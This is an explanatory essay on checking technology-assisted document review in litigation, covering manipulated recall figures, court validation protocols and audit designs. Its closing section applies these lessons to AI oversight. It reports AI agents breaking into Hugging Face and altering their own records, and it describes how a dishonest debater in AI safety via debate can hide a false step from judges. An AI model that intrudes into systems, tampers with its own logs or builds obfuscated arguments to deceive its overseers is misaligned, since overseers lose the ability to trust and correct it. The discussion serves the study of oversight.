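Reviewers can also mark too many documents responsive. If they accept anything loosely connected with the subject, the classifier will find more documents of that kind, and these will make up most of the production and most of the documents counted in measuring recall.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 documents that really answer the request and 9,000 marginal ones that the reviewers also label responsive. The search finds 400 of the 1,000 and 8,000 of the 9,000. The party can report 84% recall because it found 8,400 of the 10,000 documents it counted as responsive, but recall is 40% for the documents the other side wanted.

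Guha and colleagues describe this as a modern form of the document dump, in which a party buries useful documents among useless ones. But a conscientious lawyer could also cause it by telling reviewers to mark a document responsive whenever they are in doubt. This instruction is reasonable when people read every document, because it protects the requesting party from omissions, but it becomes risky when a classifier learns from their labels.

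The signs that reviewers applied too loose a standard of relevance are a much higher richness than expected and a production full of documents that no lawyer would use. Having reviewers mark the important documents separately helps, because the party can then measure recall on those alone. A blind check by an outside expert would also show low precision if the expert applied a stricter standard than the reviewers had.

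### When to stop, and with which tool

A party that stops at 75% recall misses a quarter of the responsive documents, mostly ones that the classifier ranked low. These will include a decisive email if it is unlike the other responsive documents. Stopping early could therefore benefit a party that knows about such an email, though a party could also stop at the same point without knowing of one, because its budget has run out.

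Guha and colleagues ran a small simulation of this. They mixed two documents connected with the standards group, an email chain and some meeting notes, with 1,329 other messages on similar technical subjects. They gave an active-learning program the email chain as its example of a responsive document and had it select one document at a time for labeling. The program classified the meeting notes as unresponsive with high confidence until about the 400th label, when it found them. A team that stopped after 300 labels would have missed the only other responsive document.

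This is one simple program looking for one document, and Guha and colleagues present it only as an illustration. The program still saved work, since someone reading the messages in random order would have needed to read about 665 on average to find the notes. The more useful lesson is that software which asks people about the documents it is least sure of will rarely ask about one it has confidently misjudged.

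It is hard to criticise a producing party for ending its review early if the parties never agreed on when to stop. Stopping early looks worse if reviewers were still finding new kinds of responsive document, or if the party changed its target after seeing the results. The main protection is a random sample of the unread documents, though a sample can miss the important documents when there are few of them.

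The last weakness in the catalogue is that a company that is often in court builds up a store of collections its lawyers have already labelled. It can test software on them and learn which programs have trouble with, say, short chat messages. Any careful buyer would want to do this, but a dishonest one could use the results to choose a program for its faults. The requesting party usually has no such store, and Guha and colleagues found that the public test collections were small and had too few newer types of document. They suggest asking a frequent litigant to explain any change in its methods since its last case.

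### One average for unlike documents

Even a true recall figure can mislead. In an example from Guha and colleagues, a collection has 1,000 responsive documents, of which 800 are technical reports and 200 are emails:

| | Responsive | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Emails | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All documents | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

A party that reports 75% is telling the truth, and the figure is in the range many lawyers accept. But the search missed three-quarters of the emails, where people are more likely to have written what they thought. This could easily happen by accident if most of the training examples were reports, or if the emails were short and full of abbreviations.

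The obvious remedy is to report recall separately for each type of document, and even a modest sample can reveal a gap this large. Suppose a validation sample contains 100 responsive documents (80 reports and 20 emails), and the search found 70 of the reports and 5 of the emails. The 95% confidence interval for recall on emails would run from about 9% to 49%, which is far too wide for a useful estimate but still entirely well below the 87.5% recall on reports.

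Recall is harder to estimate for smaller groups. The sample would probably contain none of the 21 standards documents in the earlier hypothetical, and Guha and colleagues accept that breaking down recall may not be feasible when responsive documents are rare. If the results are divided into many groups, a few will look bad by chance, so the parties would do better to choose the groups before anyone has seen the results.

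In Epic Games' antitrust suit against Apple, the parties argued over a recall figure that combined different kinds of documents. According to the plaintiffs, 2.2 million of the 3.8 million documents Apple had produced were versions of a single automatic email from its iTunes Content Manager. They told the court that Apple could report overall recall above 75% even if it had found only 57% of the other responsive documents.

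The arithmetic works if all 3.8 million documents were responsive and Apple had found every copy of the automatic email. The production contained 1.6 million other documents. If those were 57% of the other responsive documents:

Other responsive documents = 1.6 million ÷ 0.57 = 2.8 million

Missed documents = 2.8 million − 1.6 million = 1.2 million

Overall recall = 3.8 million ÷ (3.8 million + 1.2 million) = 76%

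The easy emails therefore add 19 percentage points to recall without helping anyone find a useful document. The plaintiffs used the 57% to illustrate how bad Apple's search could be without this being apparent from the overall figure; they had not measured the search itself.

The parties had foreseen the problem. Their protocol required the recall calculation to leave out any set of duplicates or automatically generated documents that made up more than 2% of the total. The automatic emails were 58% of the production, and the two sides still ended up disputing validation.

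A party can also distort the figures when it checks the sample. In the earlier million-document example, the checker found 15 responsive documents in a sample of 1,500 unread ones, which put recall at 81%. If the checker had wrongly rejected five of the 15, the estimate would have risen to 86%. Any of those five rejections might have been an honest mistake. Guha and colleagues add that counting privileged documents in recall can make the figure unrepresentative, since the party may find those documents and still withhold them.

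### The airline case

Incorrect accuracy figures made a document production look much easier to use than it was in *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Buyers of domestic air tickets had accused the four largest US carriers of conspiring to restrain competition. Southwest and American settled, which left Delta and United. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the US District Court for the District of Columbia described the problem in an opinion on whether the plaintiffs should have more time.

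United and the plaintiffs had agreed on a TAR protocol in March 2018. United would aim for recall of at least 75%, and higher if it could achieve that with "a reasonable level of precision" and a reasonable amount of extra training. It would also have people judge a random validation sample and send the plaintiffs the counts so they could calculate recall and precision themselves.

United sent its results on 27 April, one business day before the production was due. It reported figures from the control set it had used during training, and enclosed the counts from the validation sample. The two sets of figures were very different:

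| | Control set, as United reported it | Validation sample, as the plaintiffs calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 97.4% |
| Precision | 58% | 16.7% |

United then delivered more than 3.5 million documents, of which only about 600,000 were responsive. The two sides exchanged messages from May until late July before United explained that it had reported the control set figures incorrectly. The correct figures were consistent with the validation sample.

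If the 600,000 responsive documents United produced were 97.4% of all the responsive ones, there were about 616,000 in total. A search with 85% recall and 58% precision would have produced about 900,000 documents, including about 524,000 of the responsive ones. United actually produced about 2.6 million more documents than that, and only about 3% of the extra ones were responsive.

The plaintiffs had 70 lawyers reviewing the documents. At 50 documents an hour, United's production alone would have taken each lawyer 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Delta, which opposed the extension, based its estimate on three documents a minute, or 180 an hour, well above the highest claimed rate RAND had recorded for unaided review. The plaintiffs also considered ranking the production with their own TAR software, but concluded that it was unlikely to remove the millions of unresponsive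 documents.

United argued that the plaintiffs had wanted high recall and "got what they bargained for". This argument has some merit, since 97.4% recall is exceptionally good for a requesting party and, according to United, the plaintiffs had approved 85% recall without asking about precision. But the judge cited the protocol's language on reasonable precision. She granted the six-month extension because the plaintiffs had worked diligently and could not have foreseen so many unresponsive documents.

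The court did not find that United had acted in bad faith. Kollar-Kotelly attributed the unresponsive documents to a "glitch" in United's TAR production but did not say what it was. She did not decide whether United had "dumped" documents on the plaintiffs, or whether the plaintiffs had earlier said they did not want people to remove unresponsive documents by hand, as United claimed.

Guha and colleagues cite the case as something like a dump caused by over-broad labelling, but the opinion never mentions this and the figures don't fit it well. If United's reviewers had marked everything loosely relevant as responsive, the people checking the validation sample should have accepted most of the production, and precision would have looked high. Instead, they rejected five out of every six documents. Over-broad labelling could explain that result only if the reviewers had applied a much looser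 standard during training than during validation.

A very low cut-off score would explain high recall and low precision more simply, though the court made no finding about that either. United reported lower recall than it had achieved, and the plaintiffs' problem was having too much to read, so the case is not an example of a party using a good recall figure to hide documents.

The validation counts exposed the mistake. If United had sent only its two control set percentages, the plaintiffs would have had to discover the low precision by reading the documents. They still needed an expert, Maura Grossman, to support their request for more time, and nearly three months passed before United corrected its figures. Under the protocol, the 97.4% covered only the documents that the TAR software searched and excluded any that search terms had already removed.

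### Is the abuse preventable?

Guha and colleagues conclude that abuse of TAR is "possible but preventable". They expect the threat of punishment to deter deliberate tampering. They also argue that most attempts would only partly succeed, because the software may correct itself and the requesting party may find the missing documents through further searches or by questioning witnesses. A well-advised requesting party can also negotiate for better figures and methods before the search begins.

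They are more cautious about behaviour that stops short of clear misconduct. Combining requests, stopping early and reporting only an overall recall figure may all be legal, even if the producing party knows that a better search was possible. They expect most abuse to take these forms, which punishment is least likely to deter, so the requesting party is left to prevent it through negotiation.

In a later book chapter, *Gamesmanship in Modern Discovery Tech*, Guha, Henderson and Zambrano say that gaming the software is often difficult and that careful supervision can counter it, but they warn that their remedies are not foolproof.

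The law professors David Freeman Engstrom and Jonah Gelbach are more worried about supervision. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (2020), they suggest that automated discovery "might breed more abuse, and prove less amenable to oversight" than review by human readers. They expect lawyers to depend increasingly on technical experts, and discovery disputes to become arguments between those experts. A party that can't afford a good expert may never notice a trick hidden in the code.

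Guha and colleagues answer that the most complex cases usually have sophisticated lawyers on both sides, and that parties in other cases can copy earlier protocols. The airline case supports the first point. The plaintiffs had 70 lawyers, a leading expert and a right to the validation counts, and they found the discrepancy. The LinkedIn plaintiffs had no right to such counts, and the court refused their request for error rates. Copying a protocol takes little work, but the other side still has to agree to it.

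Qualcomm's case is also less reassuring than Guha and colleagues suggest when they cite it as an example of an opponent uncovering abuse through searches and witness questioning. Broadcom had the mailing list as a lead, and an opponent without it might have found nothing.

So the abuse seems preventable mainly when the requesting party has both the figures and someone who can interpret them. Engstrom and Gelbach's concern is justified for requesting parties who lack either, though more because courts limit what they can see than because of anything peculiar to the algorithms.

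Human review isn't necessarily easier to supervise. The deliberate abuses that Guha and colleagues cite from real cases didn't require machine learning. One party deleted thousands of emails to keep them from its opponent, and another installed a program to find and erase particular files. A lawyer can also bias a human review by giving reviewers a narrow definition of responsiveness, and reviewers can do as much damage by mistake, as they did in the Redgrave trial.

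A large human team does offer one protection that software lacks. If a lawyer tells two dozen reviewers to ignore a certain kind of email, they all know about it, and one of them may object. With software, one person can change a setting or a sentence in a language model's instructions without telling anybody.

But the setting and the sentence can remain on file, whereas a reviewer's reasons for rejecting a document usually disappear. Guha and colleagues cite the economists Bo Cowgill and Catherine Tucker, who observed that "Let the humans decide" is a powerful tool for anyone who wants to escape an inspection for bias.

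A neutral expert could also rerun a classifier with one document, label or setting changed and see which documents it classifies differently. This wouldn't work with a team of reviewers, who would remember some documents and judge others differently the second time. But the producing party would need to have kept all the original documents, labels and settings, and a court or an agreement would have to require it to hand them over.

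## Checks that do not rest on the producing party's word

Some court orders and agreements make the producing party hand over enough for someone else to test its search. Most rely on random samples, but they differ in who draws the sample, who labels it, whether the labeler knows what the software decided, and who sees the documents. If the producing party's own team does everything and then reports a percentage, its opponent cannot tell whether the check was careful.

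### The Broiler Chicken order

*In re Broiler Chicken* was an antitrust case against chicken producers. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, it had nearly 30 defendants and covered almost a decade of conduct in an industry worth $20 billion to $30 billion. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert expected trouble over electronic documents, so in October 2017 he appointed Maura Grossman as special master, a neutral expert who settles disputes for the court.

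The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), which Grossman signed, required early disclosure from any party that chose TAR. The party had to name its software and explain how it would train it, which documents it would leave out and how it would check quality. The other side then had seven days to raise concerns or suggest training examples. The order also set out a test for the end of the review:

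1. The producing party sorts its documents into those it found responsive, those its reviewers rejected and those the software excluded from human review.
2. It draws 500 random documents from the responsive ones, 500 from the reviewers' rejects and 2,000 from those the software excluded.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents and removes every sign of where they came from and how anyone labelled them.
4. A lawyer who knows the case labels them all.
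5. The producing party lists each document's origin and new label in a table and estimates recall.
6. It gives the requesting party and the special master the table, the estimate and every responsive document in the sample that it had not already produced, except privileged ones.
7. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If they can't agree, the special master decides.

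The lawyer in step 4 works for the producing party and may have taken part in the original review. Blind labelling limits the harm this can do, because the lawyer can't tell which documents the search missed. Rejecting a quarter of the responsive documents in every pile would leave estimated recall unchanged, since the numbers found and missed would fall by the same proportion. To inflate recall, the lawyer would have to reject a larger share of the missed documents than of the found ones. A narrow reading of the request could still do this by accident, since borderline documents are probably more common among those missed.

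The requesting party could not easily detect this, because it receives the missed documents that the lawyer accepted but not the ones the lawyer rejected. If the software excluded 950,000 documents, each document in the sample of 2,000 represents 475, so a handful of wrong rejections could hide thousands of responsive documents.

The order applies the same test to parties that use only human reviewers, so these parties must also sample 2,500 of the documents they rejected. This answers the complaint that courts hold software to a higher standard than people. The order sets no pass mark. The parties must consider both the recall estimate and whether the missed documents are important or new, which the requesting party can check by reading them.

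The test's main gap is that it never samples the documents that search terms removed at the start of the process, because it assumes the collection was still complete after any culling. Grossman and Cormack's later version added a sample of those documents, but other courts have borrowed the original. Guha and colleagues, who keep a public list of TAR protocols, found very similar tests in antitrust cases over peanut farming and estate agents' commissions.

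### Letting the other side read the rejects

The Department of Justice asks for more access in merger investigations. Its Antitrust Division has a model agreement for companies that want to use predictive coding to answer a Second Request, a detailed demand for information about a proposed merger. Under the agreement, a company may remove duplicates but may not use search terms to shrink the collection before the software runs. Its reviewers may discard documents the software selected only if the documents are privileged or the Division agrees in writing. That rule prevents losses like the one in the Redgrave trial, where reviewers rejected a third of the responsive documents.

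After training, the company generates five random samples of the documents the software rejected. The Division picks one or two and reads them itself, usually in less than a day. It then meets the company to discuss any responsive documents it found and whether more work is needed.

The Division's staff know that the software rejected everything they are reading, so the test is not blind. But they want to find responsive documents, so any bias should work against the company. Letting the Division choose from five samples also helps, because a company that wanted to tamper with the sample would have to tamper with all five. The company could still draw fifty samples and offer the five most favorable to itself. The Division could prevent this by supplying the starting number for the random draw, which determines the documents that the software picks.

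The Department of Justice's *Model Second Request* (2025) includes a similar check in its standard instructions. A company that uses predictive coding must report recall and precision and let the Department review samples of the documents the algorithm rejected. Unlike the LinkedIn plaintiffs in *Schulte*, the Department does not have to identify a deficiency first. It also has more leverage, because companies generally can't complete a merger until they have complied with the request and a waiting period has passed.

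Private plaintiffs have sometimes seen rejected documents too. In the New York housing case, they saw the first few by accident. The City had replaced unresponsive documents with blank sheets but left the text of some documents readable. The plaintiffs found five that looked responsive. The City conceded that two of these, both of which it had used to train its software, were "arguably responsive".

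In *Winfield et al v. City of New York*, Magistrate Judge Parker (2017) did not think this discredited the software. The City had trained it on more than 7,200 documents and reviewed about 100,000 in all. Parker wrote that courts should not become "super-managers" of a party's review without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce particular documents. She found no fault with the City's process, but she thought the examples suggested enough human error to justify showing the plaintiffs some rejected documents. According to eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Court Disagrees with Plaintiff's Contentions that Defendant's TAR Process is Defective*, she ordered a random sample of 300 and refused the plaintiffs' request for information about the TAR process.

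If none of the 300 had been responsive, the plaintiffs could have been 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rejected documents were. The check was rough, but it let them apply their own reading of the requests instead of accepting the City's. Less reassuringly, they got it only because of a technical error, and if the City had removed the text properly, they would have had nothing to show the judge.

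In the Valsartan litigation over blood-pressure drugs, the plaintiffs won a much larger audit. The drug company Teva had breached an earlier order by failing to consult them properly about TAR. According to the law firm Sidley, Magistrate Judge Joel Schneider held Teva to a protocol that the two sides had negotiated but never signed, including two terms Teva had rejected, but did not make it read 200,000 probably unresponsive documents by hand.

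The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Protocol Regarding Validation of Technology-Assisted Review ("TAR")* banned culling by keyword and required Teva to review at least 15% of the collection. Its figures imply a collection of about 8 million documents, of which people would read at least 1.2 million. The audit came after the last production:

1. The plaintiffs get a budget of 5,000 documents. They can spend it on documents that Teva produced or withheld as privileged, documents its reviewers rejected and documents the software excluded.
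2. At least 1,000 must be random documents that the software excluded. The plaintiffs can also write their own searches of the excluded documents and spend part of the budget on the results.
3. Teva's vendor draws the sample and removes all labels and scores.
4. Teva's reviewers label the documents, and Teva certifies under oath that they did not know where each one came from.
5. The plaintiffs read the sample too and can challenge any label. The court settles what the parties can't.
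6. Teva then reveals where each document came from and how the software scored it, and estimates recall.

The plaintiffs' own searches are the most valuable check. Suppose 20 decisive emails lie among the 6.8 million documents that nobody read, and all 20 mention a code name that appears in only 2,000 of those documents. A random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any of the emails, but the plaintiffs could find all 20 by searching for the name and reading every result, provided they knew or guessed the name.

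| Check | Who draws the sample | Who labels it | Blind? | What the other side sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broiler Chicken | Producing party | Its own lawyer | Yes | A table of labels and the missed responsive documents |
| Justice Department model | Company draws five samples, Division picks | Division staff | No | The chosen samples |
| Winfield | City | City, with plaintiffs checking | No | 300 rejected documents |
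| Valsartan | Teva's vendor, as plaintiffs specify | Teva's reviewers, subject to challenge | Yes | The audit sample |

The producing party can withhold privileged documents under all four.

### Tremblay and Cerebras

Parties may also disagree about what to measure and how precisely. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright suit brought by authors, the parties argued over whether to use recall or elusion to validate a search. Sidley reports that the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of 2 points, while OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of 5. The usual formula gives a sample of about 3,380 documents for the plaintiffs' standard and 385 for OpenAI's.

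In July 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman declined to impose either standard. He ordered the parties to disclose how they validated their searches and to report "end-to-end recall", the share of the collection's responsive documents that the whole process identified. They also had to disclose their search terms, but Illman gave the requesting party no say in choosing them because he feared delays and further disputes.

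If the parties measure end-to-end recall against the collection before culling, it accounts for relevant documents that the search terms excluded. That makes it more useful to the requesting party than elusion. But the producing party could still label the sample itself, so the requesting party has little more reason to trust the result.

Two years later, Illman approved a more detailed agreement in *James v. Cerebras Systems*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* lists the main terms for AI review. A party that uses AI must:

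- name the model, its version and the environment in which it runs
- describe any culling, and any file types that the model will not handle
- disclose all prompts and settings, and show any later change to a prompt, marked up against the old wording, within three business days
- test the documents that the AI rejected, using a sample large enough for 95% confidence and a margin of 2 points
- expect elusion of no more than 3%

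The record of prompt changes makes it hard to alter the model's instructions quietly. If someone narrowed the definition of a relevant contract halfway through the review, the other side would know within days and could object before it ended. An eDiscovery Today article expressed surprise that the parties agreed to this, since lawyers might be expected to treat prompts as protected work.

The elusion limit guarantees less, since a search can meet it and still have poor recall. It is also ambiguous unless the parties agree whether it applies to the estimate or to the whole confidence interval. A margin of error of 2 percentage points requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. If 72 of those are responsive, estimated elusion is 3%, but the true figure could be as high as 3.8%. To keep the whole interval below 3%, the sample could contain only about 55 responsive documents.

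None of the terms eDiscovery Today reports has an outsider do the labelling or lets the requesting party read the sample. So although the requesting party can follow the instructions closely, it still has to take the producing party's word for how well they worked.

### Proving that nothing responsive was left out

Sampling can only estimate what a search missed. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan (2022), in *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure*, designed a procedure that guarantees the requesting party every responsive document, even if its opponent is dishonest, without showing it the whole collection. It needs a trusted third party, such as the court system or the company that hosts the email, to run some software:

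1. The producing party gives the third party every document and marks the responsive ones.
2. The software treats each document as a point in space and looks for a flat boundary, like a linear classifier's, that puts all the responsive documents on one side.
3. It then finds the critical documents. These carry an unresponsive label, but each could switch to responsive and a flat boundary would still fit.
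4. The requesting party receives the responsive and critical documents and labels them. The court settles any disagreement.
5. The third party hands over every other document that could still be responsive, given the settled labels.

Suppose ten documents have scores from 1 to 10, and only 8, 9 and 10 are responsive. The boundary is then a cut-off score. If the producing party is honest, document 7 is the only critical one, and it is the only unresponsive document that the requesting party reads. Once the requesting party agrees that document 7 is unresponsive, documents 1 to 6 must be unresponsive too.

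The producing party only exposes more of its private documents by lying. If it tries to hide document 8, that document becomes the critical one, so the requesting party reads it and the court rules that it is responsive. No document then has a settled unresponsive label, so any of the others might be responsive, and the requesting party gets all ten. If the producing party hides document 10 instead, no cut-off fits its labels, and the third party hands over all ten immediately.

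Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan prove that no procedure with the same guarantee can reveal fewer unresponsive documents. For a large collection, the parties can run the procedure on a sample. The requesting party then trains a classifier on the result, and the third party applies that classifier to the rest of the collection.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The third party must have the complete collection, so the procedure would not have found the emails on the Qualcomm engineer's laptop. The court must be able to settle every disagreement. A flat boundary must also perfectly separate the responsive documents from the unresponsive ones, and people label documents too inconsistently for that. In the example, an honest reviewer who marked document 10 unresponsive by mistake would expose the whole collection.

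Dong, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols*, replaced the perfect boundary with random checks and built them into continuous active learning. Each round of their stricter version works like this:

1. The third party's software picks the 1,000 highest-ranked unread documents, and the producing party labels them.
2. The software finds the cut-off score that best fits those labels.
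3. The requesting party sees every document that has a responsive label or scores above the cut-off.
4. The software works down through the remaining documents and shows the requesting party some of them at random. The chance of showing the *i*th document is c ÷ i, or 100% if that is more than 1.
5. If the court finds that one of these was responsive, the requesting party sees all 1,000.

The number c sets how intensive the checks are:

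c = (2 + 2e ÷ k) × ln(1 ÷ δ)

Here e is the number of labels that don't fit the cut-off, k is the tolerance for extra errors, and δ is the acceptable risk that the check will fail. Dong and colleagues set k to 1 and δ to 1% in their experiments. If every label fits, c is about 9.2. The requesting party then sees the first nine documents below the cut-off and has a 9% chance of seeing the 100th and a 1% chance of seeing the 900th. Out of 900 documents, it would see about 51 on average. If five labels don't fit, c rises to about 55 and the average to about 209, so the producing party loses a good deal of privacy when labels are messy.

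With these settings, the requesting party has at least a 99% chance of getting nearly all the responsive documents in the round, however the producing party behaves. If the round has 200 responsive documents and the best possible cut-off would misplace 10 documents, recall is at least 95%. The proof covers one round at a time, not a whole review, and documents the software never selects go unchecked.

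Dong and colleagues also point out that a producing party could hide a responsive document far below the cut-off with little risk. That is a serious gap, because a decisive email written in unusual language may well have a low score.

The experiments used two requests from the Enron email tests, with 30 rounds of 1,000 documents. The stricter version of the method revealed up to 50% fewer unresponsive documents than showing the requesting party everything that the producing party had labelled, with the same recall. A more lenient version, in which the producing party reports a cut-off instead of labelling every document, revealed up to 75% fewer, but recall was up to 10% lower. The simulated producing party always told the truth, so the experiments measured how much privacy the method protects but did not test how well it detects lying.

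The protection is also modest in absolute terms. On one request, only 2,154 documents in the whole collection were responsive, so at least 27,846 of the 30,000 labelled documents were not. Even with a 75% reduction, the requesting party would see about 7,000 unresponsive documents, more than the entire Valsartan audit sample. Dong and colleagues suspect the protection can't be improved much. For now, an open random sample seems more practical, though it can't guarantee that the requesting party gets every responsive document.

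### Training documents or results

Requesting parties often ask to see how the other side trained its software. Early access can help them find a wrong label while it is still easy to correct. The Valsartan protocol let the plaintiffs suggest up to 100 training documents at the start, and more over the next month. It also required the parties to discuss any concerns about the training after each production. In *Actos*, a case that Parker cites, experts from both sides labelled the seed set together.

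But training documents are only indirect evidence of how well a search worked. Parker doubted that a few wrong labels among more than 7,000 had meaningfully changed the City's results. Even a perfect seed set would not show whether the review stopped too early or the software failed to read scanned pages. A blind sample of the finished work can reveal documents missed for either reason, and it discloses less about a lawyer's strategy. If a requesting party can have only one of the two, it should usually choose the sample. A language model's prompt is also worth requesting, since it is short and one bad sentence can affect the whole review.

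Results by category would help expose a search that found the reports but missed the emails, but they can require a lot of reading. Estimating 80% recall to within 5 points takes about 246 responsive documents, so separate estimates for ten requests would take 2,460. If 1% of the collection were responsive and those documents were divided evenly among the requests, someone would have to read about 246,000 randomly chosen documents to find that many. It makes more sense to agree in advance on two or three important categories and accept wider margins of error.

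### Neutral examiners and public tests

Producing parties usually object to open samples because the samples contain private, irrelevant documents. A neutral examiner could read those documents without showing them to the opponent. So far, courts have mostly used neutrals to settle disputes. Under the order in the Broiler Chicken case, Grossman received the table and the missed responsive documents, but not the rest of the sample. Judge Parker read disputed documents herself, but few judges could do that routinely.

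Having the examiner draw and label the sample would be more useful. Labeling 3,000 documents at 50 an hour would take 60 hours, plus time to learn the case. The examiner might read the requests differently from both sides, so the parties would have to agree on some examples first. But neither side would control the labels, and the requesting party would not have to see any unresponsive documents.

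Neutral experts could also test software before anyone uses it in a lawsuit. Dong and colleagues describe a proposal by Daniel Kluttz and Deirdre Mulligan to develop testing standards for review tools, much as experts review medical devices before doctors adopt them. Public test collections would let buyers compare tools on the same documents and rule out poor ones. But the available collections are dated, and the 2024 experiments still used the Enron emails. A good public score would also be weak evidence of how well a tool will work in a particular case, since the precision of Relativity's language-model tool differed threefold between Keeling's two tests.

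### The cost of checking

Requesting parties could use these demands to make a lawsuit more expensive. Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan cite the legal scholars Gelbach and Kobayashi, who warn that a party may exploit costly requests because its opponent pays most of the bill. ALM's *Retaining Control Over Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (2018) reports that some litigators have avoided TAR for fear of expensive disputes over how they used it. It criticises the *Winfield* order as an example of courts intervening in the name of transparency.

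The figures in *Winfield* suggest that checking a fixed sample adds little to the cost of review. The City had spent more than $350,000 on reviewing over 100,000 documents, or roughly $3.50 each. At that price, checking 3,000 documents would cost about $10,500, and even an expert who charged three times as much would add less than 10% to the bill. The plaintiffs' 665 extra search terms would have added 90,000 documents at a cost of about $248,000, though the City agreed to use them if its software could narrow the results.

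Sampling saves less work in small cases. Guha and colleagues list a dispute over continuous active learning, *Prescott v. Reckitt Benckiser*, that involved only 24,000 documents, so a sample of 3,000 would have been an eighth of the collection. One person could have read the whole collection in 480 hours, which might have cost the parties less than arguing about software.

Limits on sample size can prevent much of the abuse. The Valsartan plaintiffs could choose how to use their 5,000 documents, but they had to identify a problem before seeking more. The Broiler Chicken order let a party object that its sample was disproportionately large. A judge could also charge the requesting party for any further sample and refund the money if that sample turned up important documents.

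Arguments over individual labels are harder to limit. The Valsartan protocol let the plaintiffs challenge any of the 5,000 labels, and lawyers disagree about responsiveness often enough to produce hundreds of disputes. A judge or special master could refuse to hear most of them and rule only on those that might change whether the producing party has to search again.

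## Does the experience carry over when an AI system produces the material?

AI developers now have a problem much like that of a company with a million emails. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. The paper also quotes an OpenAI researcher who sees "really no choice" but to have a second copy of a model read what the first one wrote.

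Perhaps people who can't read everything an AI system writes could have other AI tools check it and examine a small part themselves, as lawyers do with documents in discovery. Researchers who study this idea rarely discuss discovery, so the comparisons with litigation below are inferences, apart from one remark about legal arguments.

### The conditions that make document review checkable

Lawyers can check a document search because the collection is fixed, a person can judge each document separately, an outsider can insist on a random sample, and courts can punish cheating. AI-written material meets these conditions unevenly:

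| | Long argument | Code | Work records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed material | Only after the system submits it, and the system can write another version | A saved version is fixed, but the software around it may change | Yes, if the logs captured everything |
| Items a person can judge one at a time | A person can judge each step, but the conclusion may need all of them | Often not, because a change can break something elsewhere | Sometimes, though an action may make sense only alongside earlier ones |
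| Random samples the producer doesn't choose | Easy to draw | Easy with access to the code | Easy with access to the complete logs |
| Penalties for cheating | Training can penalise a system for flaws that someone exposes | The engineer who approved the code may have to answer for it | The company may have to answer for missing logs |

Most documents in discovery existed before the lawsuit, so their authors weren't writing for the reviewers. An AI system may produce an argument specifically to satisfy a checker, and can try again if the checker rejects it. Each attempt gives a bad argument another chance to pass, just as repeating an elusion test gives a bad search another chance to pass.

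Of the material an AI system produces, records of its work look most like a document production. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a transcript as a log of an AI agent's instructions and reasoning, the software tools it used and what they returned. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers used about 1,300 transcripts to study how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

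Like a requesting party, the researchers depended on the other side for the collection and on software for much of the reading. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and added more after the researchers pointed out gaps. The data still left out a small part of the relevant activity, and agents had altered some of the records. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they describe those agents as often unreliable.

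Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors choose a piece of AI research work and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and repeated failures would suspend the team's right to release anything. This resembles a court-ordered sample with a penalty attached, but it tests whether people understand the work, which could still be wrong.

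### AI safety via debate

The hardest condition to meet is that a person can judge one item at a time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to reduce a long argument to one small question that a person can answer:

1. Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, including objections to each other's.
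3. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

The paper illustrates the method by counting prime numbers, but the method would work the same way for responsive documents. Suppose one system, Alice, says that a collection of a million documents contains 50,000 responsive ones, with 27,000 in the first half and 23,000 in the second. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. The other system, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it in two and gives a count for each part. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single document, and the judge reads it.

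The judge can therefore catch a false total by reading one document, whereas a random sample would give only an estimate. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could confirm only answers that come with a proof that can be checked quickly.

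Their one experiment was much simpler. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and the judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### When neither side can find the flaw

In the document example, Bob has to know which half contains the mistake. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often keep their opponents from knowing this. When people debated physics problems in front of human judges, a debater could defend a wrong answer with a long argument whose faulty step neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

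One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a very large number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller factors but can't find them. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, but they give a method that works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. The debater can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

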